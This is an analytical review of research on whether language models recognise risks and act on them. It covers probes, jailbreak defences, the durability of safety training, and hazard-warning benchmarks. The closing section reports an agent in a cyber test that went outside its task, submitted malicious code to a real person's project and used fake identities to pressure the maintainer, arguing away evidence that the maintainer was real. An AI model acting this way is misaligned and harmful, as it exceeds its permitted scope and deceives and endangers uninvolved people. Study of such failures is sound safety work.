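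The signal is less accurate when the harmless prompts are also about sensitive subjects. For the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 98.9% on a test that mixed jailbreaks with everyday instructions, but 78.9% on one that mixed forbidden questions with harmless questions on sensitive subjects. GPT-5-mini scored lower on the second test, at 75.6%. Song and colleagues attribute half of AISA's success to their training data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method only reads out an awareness the model already has.

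AISA also reads activations at the last marker, where Zhao and Cao found that activations follow the model's tendency to refuse. AISA may therefore be partly amplifying a weakened refusal rather than recognition of harm.

### Showing a model its own reasoning

Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, looked for unused recognition without opening up the model. They worked with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. When a model had answered a harmful request unsafely, they showed it the request and its own reasoning again, and asked it to assess whether it had considered safety adequately. They call the ability to spot the risk at this point "latent safety awareness". The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B were:

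| Test set | Requests answered unsafely | Risk identified on review |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 35.2% | 82.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 44.0% | 69.7% |
| XSTest, harmful half | 20.0% | 87.5% |
| WildJailbreak | 49.9% | 44.8% |

The second column covers only the requests counted in the first. Qwen3-8B identified the risk in 60% of its AdvBench failures and 100% of its XSTest failures, but it failed only about ten times on AdvBench and once on XSTest.

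After failing to act on a hazard, these models could often recognise it when asked, which is the second of the four grades. But the review question hints that something may be wrong, and the rates come only from harmful requests, so a model that finds a problem whenever someone asks could score as well as one that recognises risk. Recognition was also lowest on WildJailbreak, which uses disguised requests, where a model most needs to recognise risk.

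Miao and colleagues then trained the models to write such a review between the reasoning and the answer when a request seems risky. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 42.8% to 23.2%, and refusals of harmless XSTest requests fell slightly, from 3.2% to 2.0%. The models wrote all the training examples, so no stronger teacher explained the dangers to them. But the source datasets labelled which requests were harmful, so the training added information about when to be careful. The method is also ordinary post-training, so activating existing knowledge may in practice involve much the same work as adding safety afterwards.

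### Risk Awareness Injection

Models that accept images may fail to connect a dangerous image with what they know from text. *Risk Awareness Injection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "risk signal dilution". In successful attacks on Qwen2-VL, the image tokens were less similar to the model's vectors for words such as "violence" than in failed attacks.

Their remedy needs no training. It compares each image token's vector h with the vector uₖ of each risk word, using cosine similarity sₖ, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Where the similarity exceeds a threshold, the method adds the risk word to the image token:

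h′ = h + Σ sₖ · uₖ / ‖uₖ‖.

It does this once, before the first layer, and changing 0.5% to 1% of the image tokens is enough. The reported attack success rate against LLaVA-1.6-7B fell from 73.2% to 10.4% for captioned pictures about illegal activity.

In the results table for DeepSeek-VL-7B, the rate with Risk Awareness Injection is 15.3% of the undefended rate in every category of harm, and the rate with each rival defence is also a fixed fraction of the undefended rate. Separate measurements would hardly ever come out in exact proportion, so the table deserves little weight until the researchers explain the pattern. The idea fits the activation view, since the risk vectors come from the model's own vocabulary. But someone still has to choose the words, and "violence", "illegal" and "pornography" wouldn't draw attention to a physical hazard such as a pan of hot oil.

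### What a probe may have learned instead

Much of the case for latent awareness depends on probes, and a probe can succeed by detecting wording or format. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one collection of harmful requests and tested them on others. For the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 99.5% on the original collection to 41.7% on AdvBench and 29.0% on HarmBench. On familiar data, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes.

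The team then had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe trained on AdvBench and ordinary instructions still flagged about 79% of the altered AdvBench requests. After GPT-4o rephrased these requests, the probe flagged only 4%. It had evidently learned to recognize the form of AdvBench requests.

This is strong evidence against trusting one probe's classifications on all data, but it doesn't show that models lack a representation of harm. AdvBench and HarmBench contain only harmful requests, so a low score on them means the probe's threshold was wrong for the new data. The probe might still rank harmful requests above harmless ones. Cao and colleagues tested probes at the request's last token on requests from new sources. The probes flagged only 27% to 51% of the harmful requests, but their AUC, which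 measures ranking and doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.83 to 0.96 against ordinary requests and 0.67 to 0.93 against harmless requests written to look harmful. The signal is therefore real but much weaker than the near-perfect scores on familiar data suggest.

Wang, Wei and colleagues also asked the chat models directly whether requests were safe. The models classified at least 96.5% of the harmful ones and 99.8% of the harmless ones correctly, so they evidently had information about safety that the probes didn't detect. But this test used the original requests, and counting words also works well on those. Asking the models about the bread recipe would have been more informative.

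### Does the model use the signal?

Even a probe that tracks harm perfectly may read information that the model ignores. Researchers can test this only by changing the activations and watching what happens, as Zhao and colleagues did with their steering. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, followed the signal from one part of the network to another. They measured how strongly an activation favours refusal by

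R = ln(P_refuse / P_comply),

where the two terms are the total probabilities of a set of refusal words and a set of compliance words if the model had to choose its next word from that activation. Suppose an MLP block raises the refusal words from 0.1 to 0.6 and lowers the compliance words from 0.4 to 0.2. R then rises from −1.39 to 1.10, so the block has contributed 2.49 towards refusal.

Harmfulness was easiest to read from attention outputs, especially in early layers, while late MLP blocks contributed most to refusal. When the researchers altered early attention outputs, R changed at the end of the network. When they also restored the later MLP outputs to their original values, much of that change disappeared. So information about harmfulness travels from attention through the MLP blocks to refusal, which a probe alone could not have shown.

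The same measurements varied by jailbreak method. Under PAIR and AutoDAN, two automated methods, models still showed a fair amount of risk recognition but rarely refused. ReNeLLM, which wraps a request in a harmless-looking scenario, produced the weakest recognition and succeeded most often. Activating latent knowledge should help against PAIR and AutoDAN, but less against ReNeLLM because there is less recognition to activate. The reasoning models likewise often missed the risk in disguised requests.

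Weng and colleagues used both signals to decide whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both to a prompt. On jailbreaks that had previously worked, the success rate fell from 96% to 35%. On harmless requests that models had previously refused, the refusal rate fell from 89% to 56%. A fixed safety reminder did slightly better on the jailbreaks, with a 30% success rate, but left the refusal rate on the harmless requests at 85%.

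### Evidence from base models

Only tests on models without post-training can show that pretraining produced the recognition of risk. Zhao, Cao and Miao tested chat or reasoning models, and Risk Awareness Injection works on finished vision-language models.

Song and colleagues rely on uncensored models instead. More than 45% of the uncensored Llama's replies to harmful requests were refusals or only slightly helpful, which they interpret as a sign of risk awareness from pretraining. But this model had been instruction-tuned, which may have taught it some caution, and an unhelpful answer can also come from a lack of ability. They also found that probes trained on chat, uncensored, safety-trained and deliberately unsafe versions of Llama had similar weights. Each probe has 128 weights, so the cosine similarity between two random probes has a standard deviation of about 0.088 (1/√128), and many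 pairs exceeded three times that. This suggests that the versions share a representation of harm, but the comparison included no base model, so it can't show that the representation came from pretraining.

Weng and colleagues provide the best evidence, from 18 pairs of base models and their post-trained versions, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve detection. But post-training did strengthen the MLP blocks' contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs. A measure of how strongly the blocks promoted refusal words relative to comparable sets of other words rose from 1.10 to 4.20, where 1 means no difference. If this is right, post-training mainly teaches models to act on a distinction they can already make.

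However, the base-model probes may also have learned to detect wording rather than risk. Wang, Wei and colleagues tested probes on three base models, and the probes caught only 33% to 47% of AdvBench requests, about the same as on the chat versions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* shows that base models continue a refusal once researchers have begun it, but this does not settle whether the models recognise risk, because the researchers have already decided that the request should be refused.

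Developers now also include synthetic text and examples of instruction following in ordinary pretraining, so a recent base model may have learned about refusals from more than the open web. Experiments that changed the pretraining text suggest that the usual mixture can be improved on, so a model may learn to recognise some risks from it, but not as well as it needs to. Base models recognised toxicity better after training on 4chan posts, and in the timing study by Sam and colleagues, probes separated safe from unsafe text better when the safety material started earlier in pretraining.

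Nearly all of this evidence concerns harmful requests. If a user tells a household robot to lay the table while oil heats on the stove, the request contains nothing for these probes to detect. The training data for the robot's model surely included text about kitchen fires, but only a test that gives no hint of danger can show whether the model would apply that knowledge to the pan.

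## Whether safety learned in pretraining survives later training, and what it costs

If ordinary pretraining already teaches models to recognise much of what is harmful, the main remaining reason to add safety material at that stage is that its effects might survive later training. The evidence so far is mixed. SafeLM's safety held up better than an ordinary model's after fine-tuning on mathematics, but the safety reflections that Li and colleagues built into pretraining failed when later training data left them out. Plaut's agents kept most of the safety they had learned in post-training.

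### Alignment elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the best-known theoretical reason to expect safety learned in pretraining to last. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they argue that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining when it is trained further. They call this elasticity.

In their argument, a language model is a program for compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Better predictions therefore make the compressed text shorter. Because a model has limited capacity, it saves the most bits by fitting its largest dataset. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion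 of post-training. Saving 0.01 bits per token would shorten the pretraining text by 59 billion bits, but the post-training text by only 0.45 billion.

Suppose someone now adds a small third dataset, such as a company's menu orders. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the model's fit to both earlier datasets gets worse, and that up to a constant factor

loss of fit to post-training data ≈ k × loss of fit to pretraining data,

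where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the post-training data. For Olmo 3, k is about 132. If the menu orders cost the model 0.001 bits per token on its pretraining text, they would cost it about 0.13 on its post-training text. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to a stiff spring and a weak one joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further.

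The proof assumes that the texts in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common texts and many rare ones. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their theory. The proof also assumes that the datasets are independent, which is less true now that developers include instructions and refusals in pretraining data.

More importantly, the theorem ignores the order of training. It treats the model as if it had compressed all three datasets together, so 100 billion tokens of safety text should last equally well whether the model trains on them first or last. The argument therefore supports using a lot of safety text, and it favours pretraining only because that is where developers use so much text.

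### Tests of elasticity

Ji and colleagues saved three snapshots of each model during fine-tuning, then trained later snapshots to imitate earlier ones and earlier snapshots to imitate later ones. Returning to an earlier state was easier in all 27 comparisons, though in one comparison on safety data the two losses were nearly equal (0.2320 and 0.2327). But the later snapshots had already passed through the earlier states, so the test doesn't show that pretraining causes this tendency to revert.

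They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer but ended up less safe than the others. Safety initially fell more steeply in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens). If that trend continues, post-training will become more fragile as models grow. But this experiment used deliberately unsafe answers, whereas most companies fine-tune on harmless data.

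Tice and colleagues found no sign of elasticity when they fine-tuned models on harmless data. This fine-tuning preserved the benefits of their documents about well-behaved AIs, as well as the ordinary models' gains from post-training.

A model can also return to its old behaviour and still keep some effects of the training in between. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that learned to write positive film reviews and then had that training reversed until their scores matched the original model's. They still gave the positive reviews a higher probability than the original model did, which a pull towards pretraining can't explain by itself, and the difference was larger after longer initial training.

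The type of fine-tuning data probably matters as well. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the examples most likely to trigger reversion are those whose target answers differ most from the aligned model's predictions. If so, a company could protect a model's safety by leaving such examples out of fine-tuning, without changing its pretraining.

### Passing safety from one model to another

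Shang and colleagues tested whether the durable safety of a safety-pretrained model can be transferred to an ordinary one. The teacher was the base version of SafeLM, and the main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, which has the same architecture but ordinary pretraining.

They used on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's reactions to the student's own writing:

1. The student receives a prompt from SafeLM's safety data and writes a response of up to 256 tokens.
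2. At every position in that response, the teacher and the student each give a probability to every possible next token.
3. Training changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The loss, summed over all positions, is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's. To save computation, the sum covers only the student's 16 likeliest tokens. Suppose a harmful request leaves two plausible openings. The student gives "Sure" 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is 1.36. If the student moves to 0.2 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.04.

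This term made up 70% of the loss. The other 30% came from ordinary instruction tuning, which included safety examples and kept the student useful. Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on school mathematics. The table gives average attack success rates on four sets of harmful requests and average accuracy on four tests of general ability.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | General ability |
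|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM with post-training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |
| SmolLM2 with safety post-training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy, post-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12% |
| SmolLM2, trained on SafeLM's responses | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy, SafeLM as teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |

Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate by 5.00 percentage points in the student that learned on-policy from SafeLM, and by 11.58 points in the model that had only safety post-training. Both started from the same SmolLM2 model, so a difference in pretraining can't explain the gap.

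The result depended on both the teacher and the method. A teacher that had become safe only through post-training gave no lasting benefit, and neither did having the student imitate responses that SafeLM had written. Shang and colleagues argue that imitation failed because SafeLM's responses seldom contain the mistakes the student would make, so the student never learns to correct them. The student made one such mistake partway through training, when it answered a request for tools to harvest email addresses by apologising and then describing some popular tools. Later in training, it refused the request.

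The advantage was smaller for larger students from another model family. After training on mathematics, the attack success rate was 11.57% for Llama-3.2-3B and 11.86% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 18.74% and 16.66% with safety post-training alone. The advantage also shrank when the researchers mixed harmful answers into the mathematics data. With 10% harmful examples, the SmolLM2 student complied with 51.0% of a separate set of harmful requests, and the post-trained model with 57.4%. With 20%, the two complied at about the same rate, while SafeLM itself still complied with 23.2%.

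The method also worked on a model that accepts images. After fine-tuning on science questions, the success rate of attacks on this model rose from 0% to 8.82%, compared with 33.26% for a model given conventional safety training. In another experiment, the teacher was a model from *Deep Ignorance* that had never learned much hazardous biology. The student's accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose only from 31.3% to 32.0% after fine-tuning on mathematics, whereas the accuracy of a model that had unlearned the subject through RMU rose from 28.1% to 36.3%.

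These results weaken the case that how long a trait lasts depends on when the model learned it. The students had ordinary pretraining and learned their safety afterwards, yet much of it survived. By Shang and colleagues' definition, this is not native safety, because the students didn't acquire it in pretraining. The method still required someone to pretrain SafeLM, as advocates of pretraining can point out, but one small teacher may be enough for many models. The experiment doesn't show whether a teacher made robust in some other way would work as well.

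### Did safety make SafeLM less capable?

After the same post-training, SafeLM averaged 27.42% on general ability, compared with 48.00% for SmolLM2. Shang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and general ability, but Maini and colleagues, who built SafeLM, report no loss on standard benchmarks.

The two groups used different comparisons. Locuslab's model card, *SafeLM-1.7B*, gives a limit of 600 billion training tokens. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) reports training on about 11 trillion, roughly 18 times as many. Maini and colleagues compared SafeLM with a model they had pretrained in the same way on raw web text. The first two columns show their results on the four tests that Shang and colleagues used.

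| Test | Raw web text (Maini) | Full safety data (Maini) | SafeLM (Shang) | SmolLM2 (Shang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 27.4% | 28.8% | 26.6% | 49.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 18.8% | 20.0% | 21.1% | 45.8% |
| School mathematics | 7.0% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 31.8% |
| WinoGrande | 57.5% | 60.6% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| Average | 27.7% | 28.5% | 27.4% | 48.0% |

The model with no safety data was as weak as SafeLM, so the safety data did not cause the gap. The length and content of training are much more likely causes. Ben Allal and colleagues first saw SmolLM2 beat chance on MMLU's multiple-choice format after the stage that ended at 8 trillion tokens. Its average mathematics score rose from 3.2% after 6 trillion tokens to 22.1% at the end of training, because they saved their best mathematics data for last.

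This doesn't prove that safety pretraining preserves ability. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU and 20% on CommonsenseQA, so a model that already scores near those levels can't fall much further. Other tests are more informative. The model trained on raw text scored 76.0% on easy science questions and 77.2% on everyday physical reasoning, while the model trained with full safety data scored 76.4% and 76.3%. Trivia scores fell slightly, from 35.2% to 33.3%. Sam and colleagues also found no loss of ability from starting the safety material earlier. The loss from safety pretraining therefore seems small at 600 billion tokens, but nobody has measured it in a model trained for as long as SmolLM2.

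The mismatch also affects the comparison of robustness. SmolLM2 had 18 times as much pretraining as SafeLM, and elasticity theory predicts that this alone would make its safety training less durable. This could explain some of the difference between SmolLM2's rise from 2.58% to 14.16% and SafeLM's rise from 0.16% to 0.80%. A more capable model may also be better at giving answers that count as harmful. Maini and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem.

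The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Maini and colleagues measured an attack success rate of at least 20% after fine-tuning on mathematics, without SafeBeam. The same pretraining recipe scored 0.80% in Shang and colleagues' test, which used the same four sets of requests. Shang and colleagues may have fine-tuned more gently, and they always took the model's most probable next token, which can miss harmful answers that random sampling would find. A single figure for how much safety survives is hard to interpret without these details.

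### Evidence from larger models

Most controlled comparisons of pretraining data for safety use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. SafeLM has 1.7 billion, and Tice's models have 6.9 billion. Baines and colleagues used a model with about 110 billion, but it was an existing model that they trained further on their documents.

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) present JT-Safe-V2-35B as "safety-by-design" in *JT-Safe-V2*. They put structured notes before the training documents, covering facts such as the date and source, the text's logical structure, and its purpose. The notes can also include safety information. The model reads the notes but isn't trained to predict them, so they work more like the control tokens of Korbak and colleagues than like hazard labels the model has to work out for itself.

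The finished model does well on safety tests. It scored 99.8 out of 100 on StrongReject, a jailbreak test, compared with 99.0 for Qwen3.5-35B and 90.6 for Qwen3-32B. It scored 97.8 on a test of safety knowledge in Chinese, compared with 88.7 for the best of the four rival models.

But those rivals differ from JT-Safe-V2 in their data, design and post-training. JT-Safe-V2 also had safety-focused fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning that penalised unsafe answers. Any of these could explain its scores. To isolate the effect of pretraining, Feng and colleagues would have needed to give the same post-training to a second model pretrained without the notes.

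Feng and colleagues compared training with and without the notes, but they started from an already well-trained model and measured knowledge rather than safety. The notes helped throughout. In a similar comparison during fine-tuning, they raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 81.5 to 86.5. Since the notes helped when added late, these experiments give no reason to think they must be there from the start. Feng and colleagues found that when a user asked a short question, the model often failed to draw on the context it had learned, so they added a stage of fine-tuning to bring it out. They report no test of whether safety survives later fine-tuning.

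### The price of pretraining and of changing the rules

Training SmolLM2 cost about $250,000 in computing. *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses a standard estimate for the number of operations in training:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

This gives 1.1 × 10²³ operations for SmolLM2 and about 6 × 10²¹ for SafeLM, which would cost around $14,000 at the same price. Preparing SafeLM's data may have cost more. One of the two classifiers that scored its text has 7 billion parameters. Reading a token takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so if this classifier read all 600 billion tokens, it used about 8 × 10²¹ operations. Rewriting 100 billion tokens took additional computation.

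Data preparation is a smaller share of the cost for a large model, because developers can reuse the data while the cost of training grows. The largest K2-Horizon model uses about 23 billion weights per token and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or more than $5 million at SmolLM2's price per operation. This estimate is rough because that price varies with the hardware and the model's design.

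Including safety material adds little expense when a developer is already pretraining a new model. Changing the rules between models is more expensive. OpenAI, for example, now trains models to give safe completions where they might once have refused outright. A company that had filled its pretraining data with refusals would have to rewrite them and pretrain again, or use post-training to overcome what the model had learned. The more durable the pretrained behaviour, the harder it would be to change the old rules or correct any mistakes the labelling classifier made.

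Adding the material later reduces how much training a developer has to repeat. With the schedule that held up best in Sam and colleagues' experiments, a developer could return to a checkpoint from a fifth of the way through pretraining, but would still have to repeat the other 80%. Tice and colleagues added an extra stage after midtraining that used one billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the tokens in the model's earlier training. A developer could also pretrain a new SafeLM-sized teacher and distill its safety into larger models, though the benefit for the Llama students was modest.

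It therefore makes sense to divide safety material by how likely it is to change. Hot oil on a lit stove will always be a fire risk, so a developer can put that into pretraining. The rules for which chemistry questions a chatbot should answer depend on the law, the user and what other models already reveal, so they belong in a later stage that the developer can afford to repeat.

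## Whether models that recognise a hazard warn of it and avoid it

Pretraining a model on the facts about hot oil would protect the cook only if the model then used them. Several benchmarks and one serious incident show wide gaps between knowing about a hazard, noticing it and acting on it. None of the researchers compared models that had learned about danger at different stages of training, so their results inform the choice between pretraining, architecture and post-training only indirectly, by showing what goes wrong.

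### One risk, tested three ways

PaSBench is useful here because Yuan and colleagues tested the same risks in three ways. They based its 416 scenes on 288 pieces of safety advice from Chinese safety books and government websites, and ended each scene just before the accident. They ran the following tests on models from 2025 and earlier.

1. *As a fact.* The model reads the advice as a statement, says whether it is true, and explains why.
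2. *With a direct question.* The model receives the advice and the scene, and has to say whether anything in the scene goes against the advice.
3. *Unasked.* The model receives only the scene, with standing instructions to act as a reminder assistant. It gets 16 attempts at each scene.

All the models that took the fact test scored above 80%. The unasked test, which covered 36 models, was much harder. Gemini-2.5-pro, one of the best, noticed the risk in 71% of its attempts on pictures and 64% of its attempts on written logs. It missed 45% of the risks in pictures and 55% of those in logs at least once in 16 attempts. When Gemini and the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano were asked directly about scenes they had missed, they found the problem in 68% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and the type of scene.

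Gemini's misses were concentrated in certain scenes. It noticed 71% of pictured risks on average and caught 55% of them in all 16 attempts, so it must have noticed the rest in only about 36% of attempts. If it had the same 71% chance of noticing every risk, it would have caught less than 1% of them every time (0.71¹⁶). GPT-4.1-nano noticed about 30% of pictured risks in a single attempt but 87.5% at least once in 32 attempts, so these models can evidently spot far more hazards than they reliably report.

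The test design may overstate the models' abilities. Every statement in the fact test was true, every direct question concerned a scene that went against the advice, and every scene contained a danger. A model that tends to agree, or that lists every hazard it can think of, would do well on all three tests, although having to explain its answers limits this advantage. Because the benchmark has no safe scenes, it can't distinguish a model that notices the unattended oil from one that warns of danger in every kitchen.

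Most earlier benchmarks tested models only with direct questions. For example, LabSafety Bench, first released in 2024, tests them on hazards in scientific laboratories. Yuan and colleagues object that such tests assume users already know when to ask for help and what to ask. A chemist who has left a bottle of solvent beside a hot plate may not realise that it is a hazard.

Yuan and colleagues suspect that models see too few examples of speaking up unasked, because developers train them mainly to follow instructions. They suggest adding more of these examples to pretraining or post-training, without favouring either, and using reinforcement learning to reward useful warnings. The fact test showed that most models already know the dangers of hot oil, so there is less reason to add more pretraining documents that state them. Documents or conversations in which an AI interrupts another task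 to mention the oil would address the weakness more directly.

### Warnings at the wrong moment

A useful assistant also has to stay silent when nothing is wrong. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 481 videos that lead up to an accident and 259 in which nothing goes wrong. In one risky video, a baby starts climbing the rail of a crib and falls about eight seconds later. Human annotators marked the first frame that justified a warning and the frame in which the accident began. The model processed each video as it unfolded and decided every 0.3 seconds whether to warn.

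The table shows the results for four of the 13 models, all available by spring 2026. A warning counted as in time if it came at least one second before the accident, and as well timed if it also came after the danger became visible. Some of the figures combine the results that Zhao and colleagues give for each setting.

| Model | Any warning in time | First warning well timed | Well timed and named the right danger | Warned in a safe video |
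|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.6% | 30.8% | 20.0% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.2% | 28.1% | 14.3% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1% | 18.9% | 11.9% | 30.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0% | 10.8% | 3.1% | 12.0% |

The best score of any model on the strictest measure was 20.0%. Across all 13 models, higher scorers on this measure tended to give more false alarms (a correlation of 0.64). Models that warned more readily missed fewer accidents, but many of their extra warnings came before there was any hazard.

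The setting made a large difference. In home and surveillance videos, Claude Opus 4.7's first warning was well timed in 56.2% of the risky clips, and it warned in 22.7% of the safe ones. In clips from one collection of dashcam videos, the figures were 6.2% and 81.9%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that danger at home tends to stand out, as an open flame does, whereas traffic just before a collision looks like ordinary traffic. If so, a household robot may notice a burning tablecloth but miss a pan of overheating oil that looks like normal cooking.

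The scoring is somewhat harsh. A dashcam clip without an accident lasts 36 seconds on average, which gives the model about 120 chances to warn, and a single warning makes the whole clip count as a false alarm. Annotators who were unsure when a danger began chose the later frame, so some sensible early warnings count as mistakes. But Opus 4.7 gave an average of 38.9 warnings per clip without an accident, or about one for every three chances, and a driver would soon ignore or disconnect such an assistant.

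Even when these models warned at the right time, they often named the wrong danger. On average, only 57% of their well-timed first warnings identified the actual source of the risk. In one case, hail and wind were damaging a back garden, but the model warned of flames near an outdoor grill when the video showed no flames.

These results suggest that training a model only on warnings, at any stage, could make it warn more often without making it better at judging when a warning is needed. In a similar case, Google DeepMind's examples of clarifying questions taught Gemini to ask them all the time.

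The results also show the limits of one architectural solution, having a general-purpose model watch a camera continuously. The fastest model typically took 3.5 seconds to respond, and half of the valid first warnings, across all models, came 1.7 seconds or less before the accident. With that delay, many would arrive too late to help. Running Opus 4.7 on a single camera would also cost up to $12,000 a day. A small, fast detector would suit this job better if it could tell danger from routine activity.

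### Asking without mentioning danger

The prompts in PaSBench and PaSBench-Video tell the model to look for danger. In *From Sports to Safety*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also tested models without that hint. They collected 2,440 clips of sports accidents and cut each one off at the first visible sign of trouble, such as the tilted body of a trampolinist about to miss the mat. They then asked the models either a danger question (whether any danger was occurring or about to occur) or a neutral one (to describe the situation and say what most needed attention).

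Doubao-Seed-1.8, a ByteDance model, flagged a hazard in 88% of the clips with the danger question but in only 59% with the neutral question. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 78% to 42%, while GPT-5's fell only from 67% to 64%. Judging by these figures alone, Doubao seems to have recognised many hazards that it mentioned only when asked.

The researchers also had 448 clips of safe sport, which they cut at the moment of most vigorous movement. Including these clips changes the results considerably. The last two rows for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, show its results after the researchers fine-tuned it on their data.

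| Model | Question | Accident clips flagged | Safe clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | Danger | 88% | 88% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | Neutral | 59% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | Danger | 67% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | Neutral | 64% | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Danger | 43% | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Neutral | 9% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | Danger | 95% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | Neutral | 84% | 20% |

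When asked about danger, Doubao raised the alarm equally often whether or not an accident was coming, so its answers were almost useless for predicting one. It distinguished the two kinds of clip much better when the question was neutral. The fall from 88% to 59% therefore overstates how much recognition the model loses when the question doesn't mention danger, because many of the extra alarms came from the question's wording.

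This finding also weakens PaSBench's evidence that models recognise hazards when asked. Gemini and GPT-4.1-nano had to identify the specific behaviour that broke the rule, which is harder than raising an alarm. But Yuan and colleagues didn't ask the models the same question about safe scenes, so we don't know how often they would have found a fault there too. Miao and colleagues relied on a similar follow-up question to find "latent safety awareness" in reasoning models.

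The fine-tuning result is the most direct evidence that post-training can teach a model to notice hazards. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a finished chat model on about 57,000 examples, including some about safe clips, with answers that GPT-5 had written from human annotations. When asked the neutral question, the fine-tuned model flagged 84% of early hazards, up from 9%, and also gave the correct cause for 32%, up from 2%. A small model with ordinary pretraining therefore needed only modest post-training to start mentioning these hazards.

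False alarms on the neutral question also rose, from 9% to 20%. The true increase could be larger, because the researchers seem to have measured it on all 448 safe clips, most of which were also used in training. The accident clips came from the same collection as the training data, so the model may have learned what precedes a sports accident but little about other dangers.

### An agent that called its own attack harmful

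An agent can also recognise that an action would do harm and take it anyway. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

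In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer didn't accept it, and AISI found no resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

During the attack, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was because it lacked the facts. They replayed the run in a closed simulation, starting just before the attack. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet was real. They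 then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. After all 16 additions, it still attacked in every trial. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. The explicit prohibition therefore worked far better than the facts alone, which should have been enough. This is a serious weakness for risk awareness, because developers can't write a prohibition for every hazard in advance.

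The gap resembles the one that Chang and colleagues found in models controlling robot arms, and it isn't unique to Mythos 5. In AISI's replays, six of the seven models tested often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

The models' written reasoning points to two different failures. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model never raised the subject, which is a failure to notice a hazard unasked. In some of the runs that did consider harm, the model raised the possibility and then argued it away. Mythos 5, for example, took signs that the maintainer used AI tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI.

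Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model, including less capable models from Anthropic, so lack of ability is unlikely to be the cause. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. They add that such motives are hard to establish, and that the reasoning a model writes may not reflect how it reached its decision.

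### Which stage of training failed

The investigators suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lack the information about Anthropic's training needed to test this. Their suggestion fits Kutasov and colleagues' diagnosis of earlier Claude models, whose safety training was almost entirely chat. If the investigators are right, the obvious remedy is more post-training on long tasks in which the easiest way to succeed would hurt someone.

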